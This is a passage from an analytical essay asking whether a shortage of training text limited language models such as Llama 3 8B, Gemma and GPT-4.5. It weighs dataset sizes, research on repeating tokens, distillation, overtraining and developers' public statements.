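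So a run as long as Llama 3 8B's used only about 3 trillion distinct tokens of human-written English from Common Crawl and got a slightly better result. Meta may have used more, but the length of its run doesn't show that it did.

Other groups have found different amounts of good text in the same archive. For *Zyda-2* (2024), the company Zyphra merged several open datasets, including DCLM, removed overlaps and weaker documents, and ended up with 5 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), another team kept 10 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, more than twice the 4.4 trillion original tokens that Su and colleagues kept from 99. Much of the gap probably comes from removing duplicates, since Su and colleagues compared documents across all snapshots at once and their figure includes even their lowest quality tier.

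None of the three datasets reaches 15 trillion tokens, and the most carefully deduplicated one is smaller than the 7.5 trillion tokens of general knowledge in Llama 3. Meta must have drawn on sources beyond English Common Crawl, removed duplicates less strictly than Nvidia, or repeated some of its general text. The low count also raises doubts about the 2024 estimates, which imply that Common Crawl contains 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens. These estimates cover all languages, which explains part of the difference, but near-duplicates may well have inflated them.

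### The shortage that remains possible

Su and colleagues also measured how much the quality tiers differ. They sorted their documents into 20 levels. To test a level, they took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, about a third of them from that level. The top level improved the model far more than any other, while the seven levels below it were almost indistinguishable.

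The top level holds 553 billion tokens, about an eighth of the original text in the dataset. A developer training only on this text would have to go through it about 27 times to reach 15 trillion tokens. Su and colleagues cite the scarcity of high-quality tokens in explaining why they stopped applying hand-written filtering rules to them, and they generated synthetic versions of the best documents partly to get more distinct tokens.

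Developers have also tended to save their best text for the end of training. Nvidia used only its top tier of web text in the second phase, Alibaba gave Qwen3 a separate stage of about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens after the first 30 trillion, and Meta increased the share of its best sources at the very end of the Llama 3 run. A developer with too little excellent text would do this, but a developer with plenty might do the same if this order of training is effective.

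The 553 billion tokens are a limited measure of how much good text exists. They come only from English web pages, so they leave out books, papers and code held elsewhere. The selection also reflects classifiers that favour educational and instructional text, and tests that reward it. Different tests might lead to a different choice of documents.

Still, the experiment shows how a developer could have 15 trillion tokens worth training on and badly want more text as good as the best half-trillion. Meta's token count would be the same whether half a trillion or five trillion of those tokens were top-quality text.

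## Whether text limited the small models themselves

Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is a lot of text for a small model but may also have been all the text Meta had. If so, the figure is a sign that text was already scarce, and the shortage held back small models before large ones. This reading relies on Nesov's claim in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* that the data wall "comes for small models first".

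### Why small models would run out first

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with compute C can train it on C/(6N) tokens. Halving the model's size doubles the number of tokens it can process with the same compute. With the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the Llama 3 flagship, Meta could have trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 790 trillion tokens, compared with the flagship's 15.6 trillion. Few developers would use that much compute on an 8B model, but even a tenth of it would be enough for 79 trillion tokens. As compute grows, a developer that wants the best possible small model therefore runs out of text for that model long before it runs out for its compute-optimal flagship.

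Nesov's own examples are more extreme, because he assumes the developer can repeat its text up to 60 times. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 60 passes over Llama 3's text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the flagship's compute. He estimates that training a 9-billion-parameter model on 60 passes over 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three months on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Clusters of that size already existed in 2024.

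Two facts about Llama 3 seem to confirm that small models ran short of text. Meta trained all three models on about 15 trillion tokens, as if the same supply of text had limited them, and the 8B model was still improving when its training stopped.

The continued improvement is weak evidence that text limited the small models. Sardana and colleagues found no plateau even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, so a small model will probably still be improving whenever its developer stops training it. Meta had earlier stopped training LLaMA 7B at 1 trillion tokens, while it was still improving. A lack of text can't have been the reason, because Meta trained larger models in the same family on 1.4 trillion tokens of the same mix.

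### What equal token counts mean

A shortage of text would explain the equal token counts only if Meta was unwilling to repeat text. Otherwise, Meta would have trained its small models on extra passes over the same text, and their token counts would have exceeded the flagship's.

The counts could also be equal because Meta built one dataset for the flagship and used it for every model. Some of the apparent equality is rounding. Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, for example, gives the flagship's 15.6 trillion tokens as 15 trillion. The flagship's count was close to the number Meta derived from its scaling law. If Meta sized the dataset this way, the 8B model's token count mostly reflects what a 405-billion-parameter model needed.

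The 8B model's earlier data cutoff is also evidence against a common cap, because Meta had at least some newer text it could have used to train the model for longer.

Google trained its larger Gemma 3 models on more tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives totals, including images, of 14 trillion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model, 12 trillion for the 12-billion model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion model and 2 trillion for the 1-billion model. Training the smallest model on all 14 trillion tokens would have taken less than 4 percent of the compute used to train the largest, but Google trained it on only a seventh of them.

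Google seems to have set most of these token counts by a rule. The 4-billion and 12-billion models both got 1,000 tokens per parameter, 50 times the Chinchilla ratio, and the smaller Gemma 2 models got about the same. The 1-billion model got 2,000. Whatever the reason for the rule, the size of Google's text pool did not determine how long it trained its smallest models.

### Distillation as a substitute for text

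Google mentioned a limited supply of text, however, when it explained how it trained the smaller Gemma 2 models. It used distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. According to *Gemma 2*, the purpose was "to simulate training beyond the number of available tokens".

In ordinary training, the text provides one correct answer at each position. If a sentence reads "she poured the tea into the mug", the developer adjusts the model to make "mug" more probable after "the". In distillation, the teacher reads the same words and might give "cup" 60 percent, "mug" 20 percent and "pot" 5 percent. The developer then trains the student to reproduce the whole distribution by minimizing

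−Σ P_T(x) · log P_S(x)

P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to x as the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The student learns more from the same text because one sentence also shows it that "cup" would have been a good continuation, which it would otherwise have to learn from other sentences.

Google tested distillation on a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The model's average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 with ordinary training and 67.7 with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. In another test, distillation lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 for a 200-million-parameter model, from 19 to 17 for a 400-million-parameter model, and from 17 to 15 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

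Nesov infers from these perplexities that distillation gives similar performance with half the tokens. The comparison itself varied the size of the model rather than the amount of text, and showed that a distilled 400-million-parameter model matched an ordinary one with a billion parameters. The finished models also offer some evidence that distillation saves text. Gemma 2 2B averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks after training on 2 trillion tokens, while its predecessor averaged 44.2 after 3 trillion, although Google had also changed the architecture.

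The phrase "available tokens" is hard to take literally for the 2B model, which Google trained on 2 trillion tokens when it had enough text to train the 27B model on 13 trillion. The phrase could be literally true for the 9B model, which was trained on 8 trillion, only if about 5 trillion of the 27B model's tokens were repeats. Google also gives shrinking returns as a reason to use distillation, which it presents as a way to improve small models without relying only on longer training. It notes in its report that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the best earlier results by less than 1 to 2 percent.

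Distillation also takes more compute. If the 27B model was the teacher for the 9B model, as the report implies, running it on each token took about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, the same as training the student on that token. In that case, Google used roughly twice as much compute per token as in ordinary training. That would make sense for a developer short of text, but also for one that gets more improvement from better training signals than from twice as many tokens. The use of distillation is therefore weak evidence of a shortage. It does give small models a way around a shortage, but this isn't available to the largest model because no larger teacher exists for it.

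### What a repeated token is worth

The strongest evidence against the reverse reading is that a developer can reuse the same training text with little loss in performance. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of a public web text dataset. The longest runs used 900 billion tokens, and some models trained on the same text as many as 1,500 times.

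"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports experiments that fixed the model's size and the total number of training tokens and varied how much of the text was distinct. An 8.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 178 billion tokens, either in one pass over distinct text or in four passes over 44 billion tokens. The loss after four passes was only 0.5 percent higher. In a similar experiment with a smaller model, scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four passes.

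They summarized the results by replacing the number of tokens in the loss formula with an effective number D′:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats (passes minus one). The fitted constant R\* is about 15, so each pass is worth about a fifteenth less than the one before, and repetition can make a text pool worth at most about 16 times its size.

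This formula and the refitted loss constants give a rough estimate of what Meta could have gained by repeating the 8B model's training text, if all 15 trillion tokens were distinct.

| Passes over 15 trillion tokens | Equivalent fresh tokens | Share of the flagship's compute | Predicted fall in loss compared with one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 trillion | 2% | – |
| 2 | 29.5 trillion | 4% | 0.007 |
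| 4 | 56 trillion | 8% | 0.012 |
| 16 | 157 trillion | 30% | 0.018 |
| Unlimited | 240 trillion | – | 0.020 |

Four passes would have lowered the loss by slightly more than the doubling from 7.5 trillion to 15 trillion tokens did. By the same formula, the 8B model would then have matched a compute-optimal model with about 40 billion parameters instead of 34 billion.

By this estimate, a shortage of text did not limit Llama 3 8B. With the model's size and training compute fixed, Meta could process only 15 trillion tokens, so another 15 trillion of the same quality would have made no difference. With twice the compute, a second pass over the same text would have lowered the loss by about 0.007. Even if Meta had only 3.75 trillion distinct tokens and used them four times, replacing all the repeats with new text would have lowered the loss by only about 0.001. The calculation assumes that all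 the text is of equal quality, so better text could still have helped.

### Repetition at high ratios of tokens to parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues worked mostly near the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875. The value of repeated text could be different at that higher ratio.

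In September 2026, Chai and Xiong published measurements for 5 to 300 tokens per parameter in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, for 1 to 16 passes. For each run that repeated text, they found how much fresh text would have produced the same loss in a single pass, and used that to calculate the average value of a repeated token. At every ratio of tokens to parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one.

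Later passes were worth more in the more overtrained models. At 5 tokens per parameter, eight passes brought the average value of a repeated token down to zero or below, but at 300 it was still about 0.65. Chai and Xiong define a critical number of passes, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, and fit it as

R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

The tolerable number of passes over the training data is about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. Extrapolating to the ratio of Llama 3 8B would give about 16 passes over slightly less than a trillion distinct tokens. That ratio is six times higher than any measured, and the model is more than 20 times larger, so this is at best a hint that overtrained models tolerate repetition well.

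Researchers also disagree about whether repeated tokens become more or less valuable as the ratio of tokens to parameters rises. Qin and colleagues had concluded earlier in 2026 that they become less valuable. Chai and Xiong think the difference comes from method, since Qin's group inferred the values from a fitted formula. Where loss hardly changes with extra text, an error of a few thousandths in the fit greatly changes the inferred value. Chai and Xiong relied on measured losses, which seems safer, but the uncertainty beyond 300 tokens per parameter remains.

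Model size matters too when the pool of text is fixed. On one billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong got the lowest loss after about 15 passes with a 127-million-parameter model but after about 4 with a 2-billion-parameter one. They find that the cost of repetition depends on

z = (R − 1) · N/U

where R here is the number of passes. For four passes over the same 15 trillion tokens, z is about 50 times larger for a 405-billion-parameter model than for an 8-billion-parameter one, and the cost rises slightly faster than z.

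In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues compared models trained on 100, 200 and 300 million distinct tokens with models trained on 400 million, letting each make as many passes over its text as helped. Having less text raised the loss more for larger models. The usual loss formula can't reproduce this, because its penalty for limited text is the same for every model size.

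Nesov's claim therefore needs a qualification. A developer can use up its text sooner with small models, but small models also tolerate more repetition and lose less from a given shortage. This also weakens his claim as a defense of the argument from overtraining. If small models performed well enough with the available text, repetition may have been sufficient for them when it would not have been for a much larger model with the same text.

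### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Newer work goes further and asks how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text when compute is no object. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave themselves only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, both more passes and more parameters eventually raised the loss, because the models memorized their text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. This contradicts the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, in which more passes never do harm. (Muennighoff and colleagues knew about such cases and left most of them out of the fit.)

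The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorization by pulling all parameters toward zero during training. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, loss fell steadily as the models grew. Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss of these methods combined and taken to their limit.

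A single small model can keep some of the gain from averaging the predictions of several models. "Pre-training under infinite compute" reports that distilling eight 300-million-parameter models into one of the same size preserved 83 percent of that gain. A developer with little text and ample computing power could in principle do the same for its 8B model.

However, the factor of 5.17 doesn't transfer to Llama 3 8B. Kim and colleagues trained models with more parameters than training tokens, the reverse of overtraining, and much of the gain came from reducing the models' tendency to memorize. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 15 trillion tokens once has little opportunity to memorize them. Kim and colleagues also extrapolated from very small datasets when they predicted that the gains would persist with more text.

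Other groups confirm that memorization depends partly on training settings. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that repeating data beyond a certain point does harm, and that strong weight decay reduces this harm by about 70 percent. Xu and colleagues added a training task in which the model predicts the next token from text with some words hidden. For models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, adding this task to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

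Meta did not have these methods in this form when it trained Llama 3, but it could have used the simplest one, a second pass over the data with ordinary settings. Muennighoff and colleagues had published their results in May 2023, almost a year before Meta released the 8B model.

### What is known about developers' epochs

If text was the limit, we would expect developers to have repeated it, but there is little public information about whether they did. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most earlier large models had been trained for a single epoch, and that some researchers explicitly advised against reusing text. One reason for this caution was an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, in which repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse. This is different from repeating the whole dataset a few times.

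There were exceptions. The developers of Galactica, a family of models for scientific text with up to 120 billion parameters, trained for 4.25 epochs, and performance kept improving throughout. The StarCoder 2 developers repeated code, and Meta repeated books and Wikipedia articles for its first LLaMA models. All of these kinds of text, including scientific text, are scarce compared with web pages.

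These cases suggest that developers repeated text where a particular kind was scarce, not that they had run out of text in general. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies training mixes in which one component is unlimited and the others are severely limited. For Llama 3 8B, the number of passes over each source would settle much of the question. Without it, nobody outside Meta can rule out that ordinary web text was plentiful while Meta was already repeating mathematics and code several times.

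### Why Meta may have stopped at 15 trillion

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason for stopping in an April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel for the podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said that Meta had expected the 70B model to level off more by 15 trillion tokens, but that "even by the end it was still learning". More tokens would probably have made it somewhat better. He described the choice as one between using Meta's chips to train the 70B model further and starting to test ideas for Llama 4.

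This is the most direct testimony about the decision, and it suggests that compute was the limit. But Zuckerberg was talking about the 70B model, and he did not say whether the extra tokens would have been fresh text or repeats. He was also promoting a new product, which may have made him less willing to admit a shortage. Still, he himself brought up the option of more tokens, and he said Meta had not yet distilled smaller models because its chips were fully occupied with the flagship.

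The shortage of chips better explains why Meta stopped training the 70B model than why it stopped training the 8B one. In the interview, Zuckerberg said Meta's two large training clusters had 22,000 or 24,000 chips each. Based on the chip hours Meta reported, three more passes over 15 trillion tokens would have occupied a 24,000-chip cluster for about five weeks with the 70B model and about a week with the 8B model.

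A week on one cluster is little computing time for a model that more than a million people might download, but the predicted gain is also small, a fall in loss of about 0.012 or less. The formula probably overstates the value of extra text in very long runs, as Sardana and colleagues found. Meta may have judged the gain not worth a week, or nobody may have considered the 8B model separately once the dataset was ready.

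Developers usually set the length of a training run in advance because they lower the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment after each batch, on a schedule that ends with the run. By the time Meta could see that the models were still improving, the learning rate was presumably near its minimum, and the rest of the company was waiting for the models. If Meta expected the models to level off when it chose the length, as Zuckerberg's account suggests, it had little reason to prepare more text or plan more passes.

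### Harm to later fine-tuning

Developers may also have a technical reason to stop pretraining. They usually fine-tune a pretrained model, for example to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining.

For their main evidence, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of OLMo-1B in the same way. This open model has about a billion parameters, and its developers published copies from different stages of training. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on several standard tests, roughly level with a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

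They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. In smaller experiments, they added random noise to the parameters of models trained for different lengths of time, and the same amount of noise did more damage to those trained longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can destroy more of what a long-trained model has learned. More pretraining helps at first, but eventually this extra damage outweighs the benefit.

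Overtraining began to harm OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, which is not far above the ratio for Llama 3 8B. But it is unknown whether the harm depends on this ratio. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

They also point out that all the copies in the OLMo-1B comparison came from one run, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate is a large part of the cause. As it falls, models become sharper, meaning that small changes to their parameters alter their predictions more. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once its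 developers lowered the rate. The damage from fine-tuning rose at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens alone does not cause the harm, and recommend fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that still works. They acknowledge that most of their experiments use models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and that their evidence does not prove causation. Their explanation also doesn't account for all of Springer and colleagues' results. In that team's smaller experiments, on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, every model finished training with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained for longer were more fragile.

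Changing the fine-tuning method can apparently remove the problem in some cases. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests shifting training gradually, rather than abruptly, from ordinary text to instructions. With the gradual shift, the best result on one instruction dataset came from the copy of the model with the most pretraining.

Overtraining therefore does harm fine-tuning in some small models, but this is unlikely to be why Meta stopped at 15 trillion tokens. Zuckerberg expected more training to improve the 70B model, and the main study of this effect appeared eleven months after the release. Alibaba later trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, about 60,000 per parameter, so it evidently did not consider a few thousand tokens per parameter to be the limit.

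### Observations that separate the explanations

A developer's reason for stopping training is likely to affect how it treats its other models and what it does when it gets more text.

| Reason for stopping | Passes over ordinary web text | Token counts within a family | When the developer gets more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text ran out | Several, unless the developer avoids repetition | At least as many for small models as for large ones | Small models get more tokens at once |
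| Returns too small for the compute | About one | Depend on each model's size and expected use | Little change for small models |
| One dataset for all models | About one | Equal | All counts rise together |
| Harm to fine-tuning | Few | Lower for smaller models | Little change for small models |

A developer might train its small and large models on the same number of tokens, in a single pass, either because they share a dataset or because it has run out of text and wants to avoid repetition. Alibaba's Qwen models are also consistent with both explanations. Alibaba doubled its training set between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 and used all of it for every Qwen3 model. It may have been waiting for more text for its small models, or it may simply have trained every model on the new dataset.

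Qwen2 is more informative, because Alibaba used its enlarged set of 12 trillion tokens only for the smallest model. For the larger models, the quality of the additional tokens and the returns from training on them mattered more than how many were available. Google trained its smaller Gemma models on fewer tokens than its larger ones, which is also consistent with a judgement about returns, or possibly about fine-tuning, but not with having run out of text.

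A developer could test whether text is the limit by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion distinct tokens, then continuing one copy on 15 trillion fresh tokens and another on a second pass over the old ones. If the copy given fresh text did clearly better, the supply of text would be limiting longer runs. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues predicts a difference in loss of less than 0.001, too small to notice in most benchmarks. A third copy, continued on much better text, would probably show a larger difference, which would point to a shortage of high-quality text that token counts don't measure.

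## Whether frontier models met a different limit

Another 15 trillion tokens of the same quality would hardly have improved Llama 3 8B, but the same text pool can still be too small for a frontier model.

### How large a run a text pool can feed

If each token is read only once, a pool of D tokens is enough for compute-optimal training runs of up to C = 6D²/r FLOP, where r is the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Because r is uncertain for very large runs, the table uses both 20, the Chinchilla value, and 40, which is close to the value implied by Meta's scaling law for its flagship model.

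| Text pool | Largest run if r = 20 (FLOP) | Largest run if r = 40 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 36 trillion tokens, as for Qwen3 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

Villalobos and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio, that calls for about 13 trillion tokens. Other estimates for GPT-4 are closer to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 8 trillion tokens. Meta's 15 trillion tokens are therefore good evidence that a developer could collect enough text for a run the size of GPT-4 by early 2024. (With the higher compute estimate and a ratio of 40, the run would need 18 trillion, slightly more than Meta used.)

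OpenAI released its next much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. According to tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which would be between 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size needs 26 to 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and 37 to 58 trillion at 40. Llama 3 is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI had that much text. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 are better evidence, but they include several trillion synthetic tokens.

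Four passes over Meta's 15 trillion distinct tokens would provide 60 trillion training tokens. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of the tokens, so the largest run the data could support would be sixteen times larger than with a single pass. That is 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, or 5.4 × 10²⁶ at 40, so even Meta's pool would have been enough for a run like GPT-4.5.

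It is uncertain whether four passes work as well at that scale. Muennighoff's group found little harm from them, but its 8.7-billion-parameter run used about 10²² FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than GPT-4.5. Larger models also tolerate less repetition of a fixed pool. But Chai and Xiong's measure of the harm from repetition, called z, is only 0.23 for a 2-trillion-parameter model that trains on 41 trillion tokens from a pool of 15 trillion. It was 0.59 for Muennighoff's run, where repetition raised the loss by only half a percent. If the measure holds for models this large, repetition should do little harm, but nobody has published a test of this.

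Mixture-of-experts models complicate the calculation. Training compute depends only on the active parameters, but the others also store what the model learns. Suppose such a model performs as well as an ordinary model with k times its active parameters. In the loss formula, with equal exponents for size and text, the best number of tokens per active parameter is then k times higher as well, and the largest run a pool can feed becomes:

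C = 6D²/(kr)

With k = 3, Meta's 15 trillion tokens are enough for a run of only 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 71 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model needs as much text as a dense model to reach a given loss but only a third of the compute, so a developer that adopts the design runs out of text at a smaller compute budget.

### What it would take to overtrain a flagship

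To match the 8B model's ratio of tokens to parameters, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 flagship would have needed about 760 trillion training tokens. That is more than the 510 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the whole indexed web before filtering. Training would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times what Meta used for the flagship.

At a fixed ratio r of training tokens to parameters, training compute is 6rN², where N is the number of parameters, so a model 50 times larger needs about 2,500 times as much compute. Even with unlimited text, Meta did not have enough compute to train its flagship at anywhere near the 8B model's ratio. The flagship's low ratio of 39 tokens per parameter is therefore weak evidence about Meta's text supply.

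A smaller degree of overtraining is more realistic for frontier models, and Villalobos and colleagues consider 5x reasonable. They calculate that with 5x overtraining, text would become a bottleneck at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for compute-optimal models.

The refitted loss constants and the repetition formula from Muennighoff's group give a rough estimate of how much a text shortage would raise a large run's loss. The table compares five ways to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper estimate for GPT-4.5, assuming all the text is equally good.

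| Plan | Parameters | Training tokens | Distinct tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, all fresh text | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.867 |
| Same model, repeating a 15-trillion-token pool | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.867 |
| Larger model, one pass over the pool | 5.6 trillion | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.869 |
| Overtrained 5x, all fresh text | 0.9 trillion | 91 trillion | 91 trillion | 1.869 |
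| Overtrained 5x, repeating the pool | 0.9 trillion | 91 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.870 |

The plans in the table have nearly the same predicted loss. The largest compute-optimal run possible with a single pass over 15 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.887, so every plan keeps at least five sixths of the gain from the extra compute.

Model size differs much more. A developer that refuses to repeat its 15 trillion tokens needs a model with six times as many parameters as the overtrained one to reach about the same loss. Each token then takes six times as much compute to generate. A shortage of text can therefore make inference more expensive before it makes the model much worse.

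The third plan, a 5.6-trillion-parameter model trained on only 15 trillion tokens, would probably do worse than the table suggests. Videau's group found that extra text makes extra parameters more valuable, and the additive formula ignores this effect. The formula also accounts only for the amount of text, so its predictions would not reflect a shortage of good mathematics or code in the pool.

### Overtraining for profit

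In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues ask how much a profit-seeking developer would overtrain, and whether it would run out of compute or text first. The developer chooses the model's size N, its training tokens D and the price P of each token it sells. It maximizes

I(P − 2N) − 6ND

where I is the number of tokens sold. Prices are in units of compute, so each token brings in P and costs 2N to generate, and training costs 6ND. Training and inference together must use exactly the compute the developer has:

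6ND + 2NI = C₀

The number of tokens sold depends on the model's quality and price:

I = I₀ · L^(−q) · P^(−h)

L is the part of the loss that training can still reduce, the sum of the size and text penalties. A one percent cut in L raises demand by about q percent, and a one percent cut in price raises it by about h percent. (Villalobos and colleagues write r instead of q, but it has nothing to do with tokens per parameter.)

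The price exponent h largely determines how attractive small models are to developers. Suppose a developer halves the size of its model and trains it on more text to keep the same quality. If it charges a fixed multiple of its serving cost, the price halves too. At h = 1.1, customers buy slightly more than twice as many tokens and spend 7 percent more in total. At h = 2, they buy four times as many and spend twice as much, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to replace parameters with text.

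Villalobos and colleagues only try values of h above 1, because people usually spend more on a good in total when its price falls. They set q to at least 7. By their estimate, L falls with compute to the power 0.15, and with a lower q, a larger training run would not increase profit. (With the refitted constants, the power is nearer 0.18 and the minimum nearer 6.)

They compare three policies with a supply of 100 trillion tokens and 10²⁷ FLOP. The amounts of text below follow from the degree of overtraining and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

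| Demand assumptions | Most profitable policy | Text needed | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 7, h = 1.1 | Almost compute-optimal | 58 trillion tokens at 10²⁷ FLOP | Compute |
| q = 7, h = 2 | About 5x overtraining | 129 trillion tokens at 10²⁷ FLOP | Text, at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| q = 10, h = 2.4 | More overtraining as compute grows, about 100x at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 129 trillion tokens at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Text, before 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

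At 60 tokens per parameter, or 3x overtraining, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses 100 trillion tokens. At any higher ratio, a developer runs out of text before reaching that much compute.

Villalobos and colleagues picked the values of q and h to illustrate the range of outcomes, and nobody measured them. Changing h from 1.1 to 2 reverses the answer. The calculation also leaves out the cost of collecting text and assumes the developer sells only one model. A real developer can train a large model and a small one on the same text, then sell the large one to customers who care about quality and the small one to customers who care about price.

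Still, the calculation raises a problem for the argument from overtraining. The developer in the third row has price-sensitive customers, so it overtrains about as heavily as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. It would run out of text long before it ran out of compute.

### Smaller flagships after GPT-4

Inference costs appear to have pushed developers toward smaller flagship models. In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

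Neither company had published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for the later GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil compared these figures with a model of what it costs to run GPT-4 at various sizes. He warned that his estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then GPT-4o would be much smaller than GPT-4.

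He gives several reasons for the change. Demand grew sharply after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so inference became a much larger part of a model's cost. Developers had also moved from Kaplan's scaling law to the Chinchilla rule, which recommends smaller models and more text. Finally, reasoning models generate many intermediate steps before answering, which makes cheap and fast generation more valuable.

If GPT-4o were an ordinary 200-billion-parameter model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated range for GPT-4, it would have needed 17 to 42 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model trained with the same compute would have needed only 8 to 13 trillion. A developer can therefore need more tokens than a 15-trillion-token pool contains without using more compute than GPT-4 did.

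The actual figure for GPT-4o may be quite different, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training compute. Erdil also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled their smaller models from larger ones. A developer can do this by having the large model write training text for the small one, which reduces the need for new human writing.

The move to smaller flagships from 2023 to 2024 is some evidence against a severe shortage of text. A developer with spare compute and too little text would probably train larger models on the text it had. The leading developers instead made their models smaller, which requires more text for the same compute unless distillation and synthetic data can substitute for it. But a developer that valued saving on inference enough might make its models smaller even when text was rather short, and accept more repetition.

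Unlike small overtrained models, GPT-4.5 was very large and expensive to run. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, lists OpenAI's prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. According to Fortune (2025), these were 15 to 30 times the prices of GPT-4o, and OpenAI was still deciding whether to offer the model to outside developers in the long term. The cost of serving a model to many people can therefore limit the size of a flagship even when the developer has enough chips and text to train a bigger one.

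### What developers said about their own limits

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the most famous statement about a shortage of text while accepting an award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. Dastin (2024) reports in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* that he predicted the end of pretraining as we know it. Sutskever said that compute was growing but "the data is not growing, because we have but one internet". In a transcript in xiyuanyang-code's *Pre training Is Dead*, he also calls data the fossil fuel of AI and says "we've achieved peak data".

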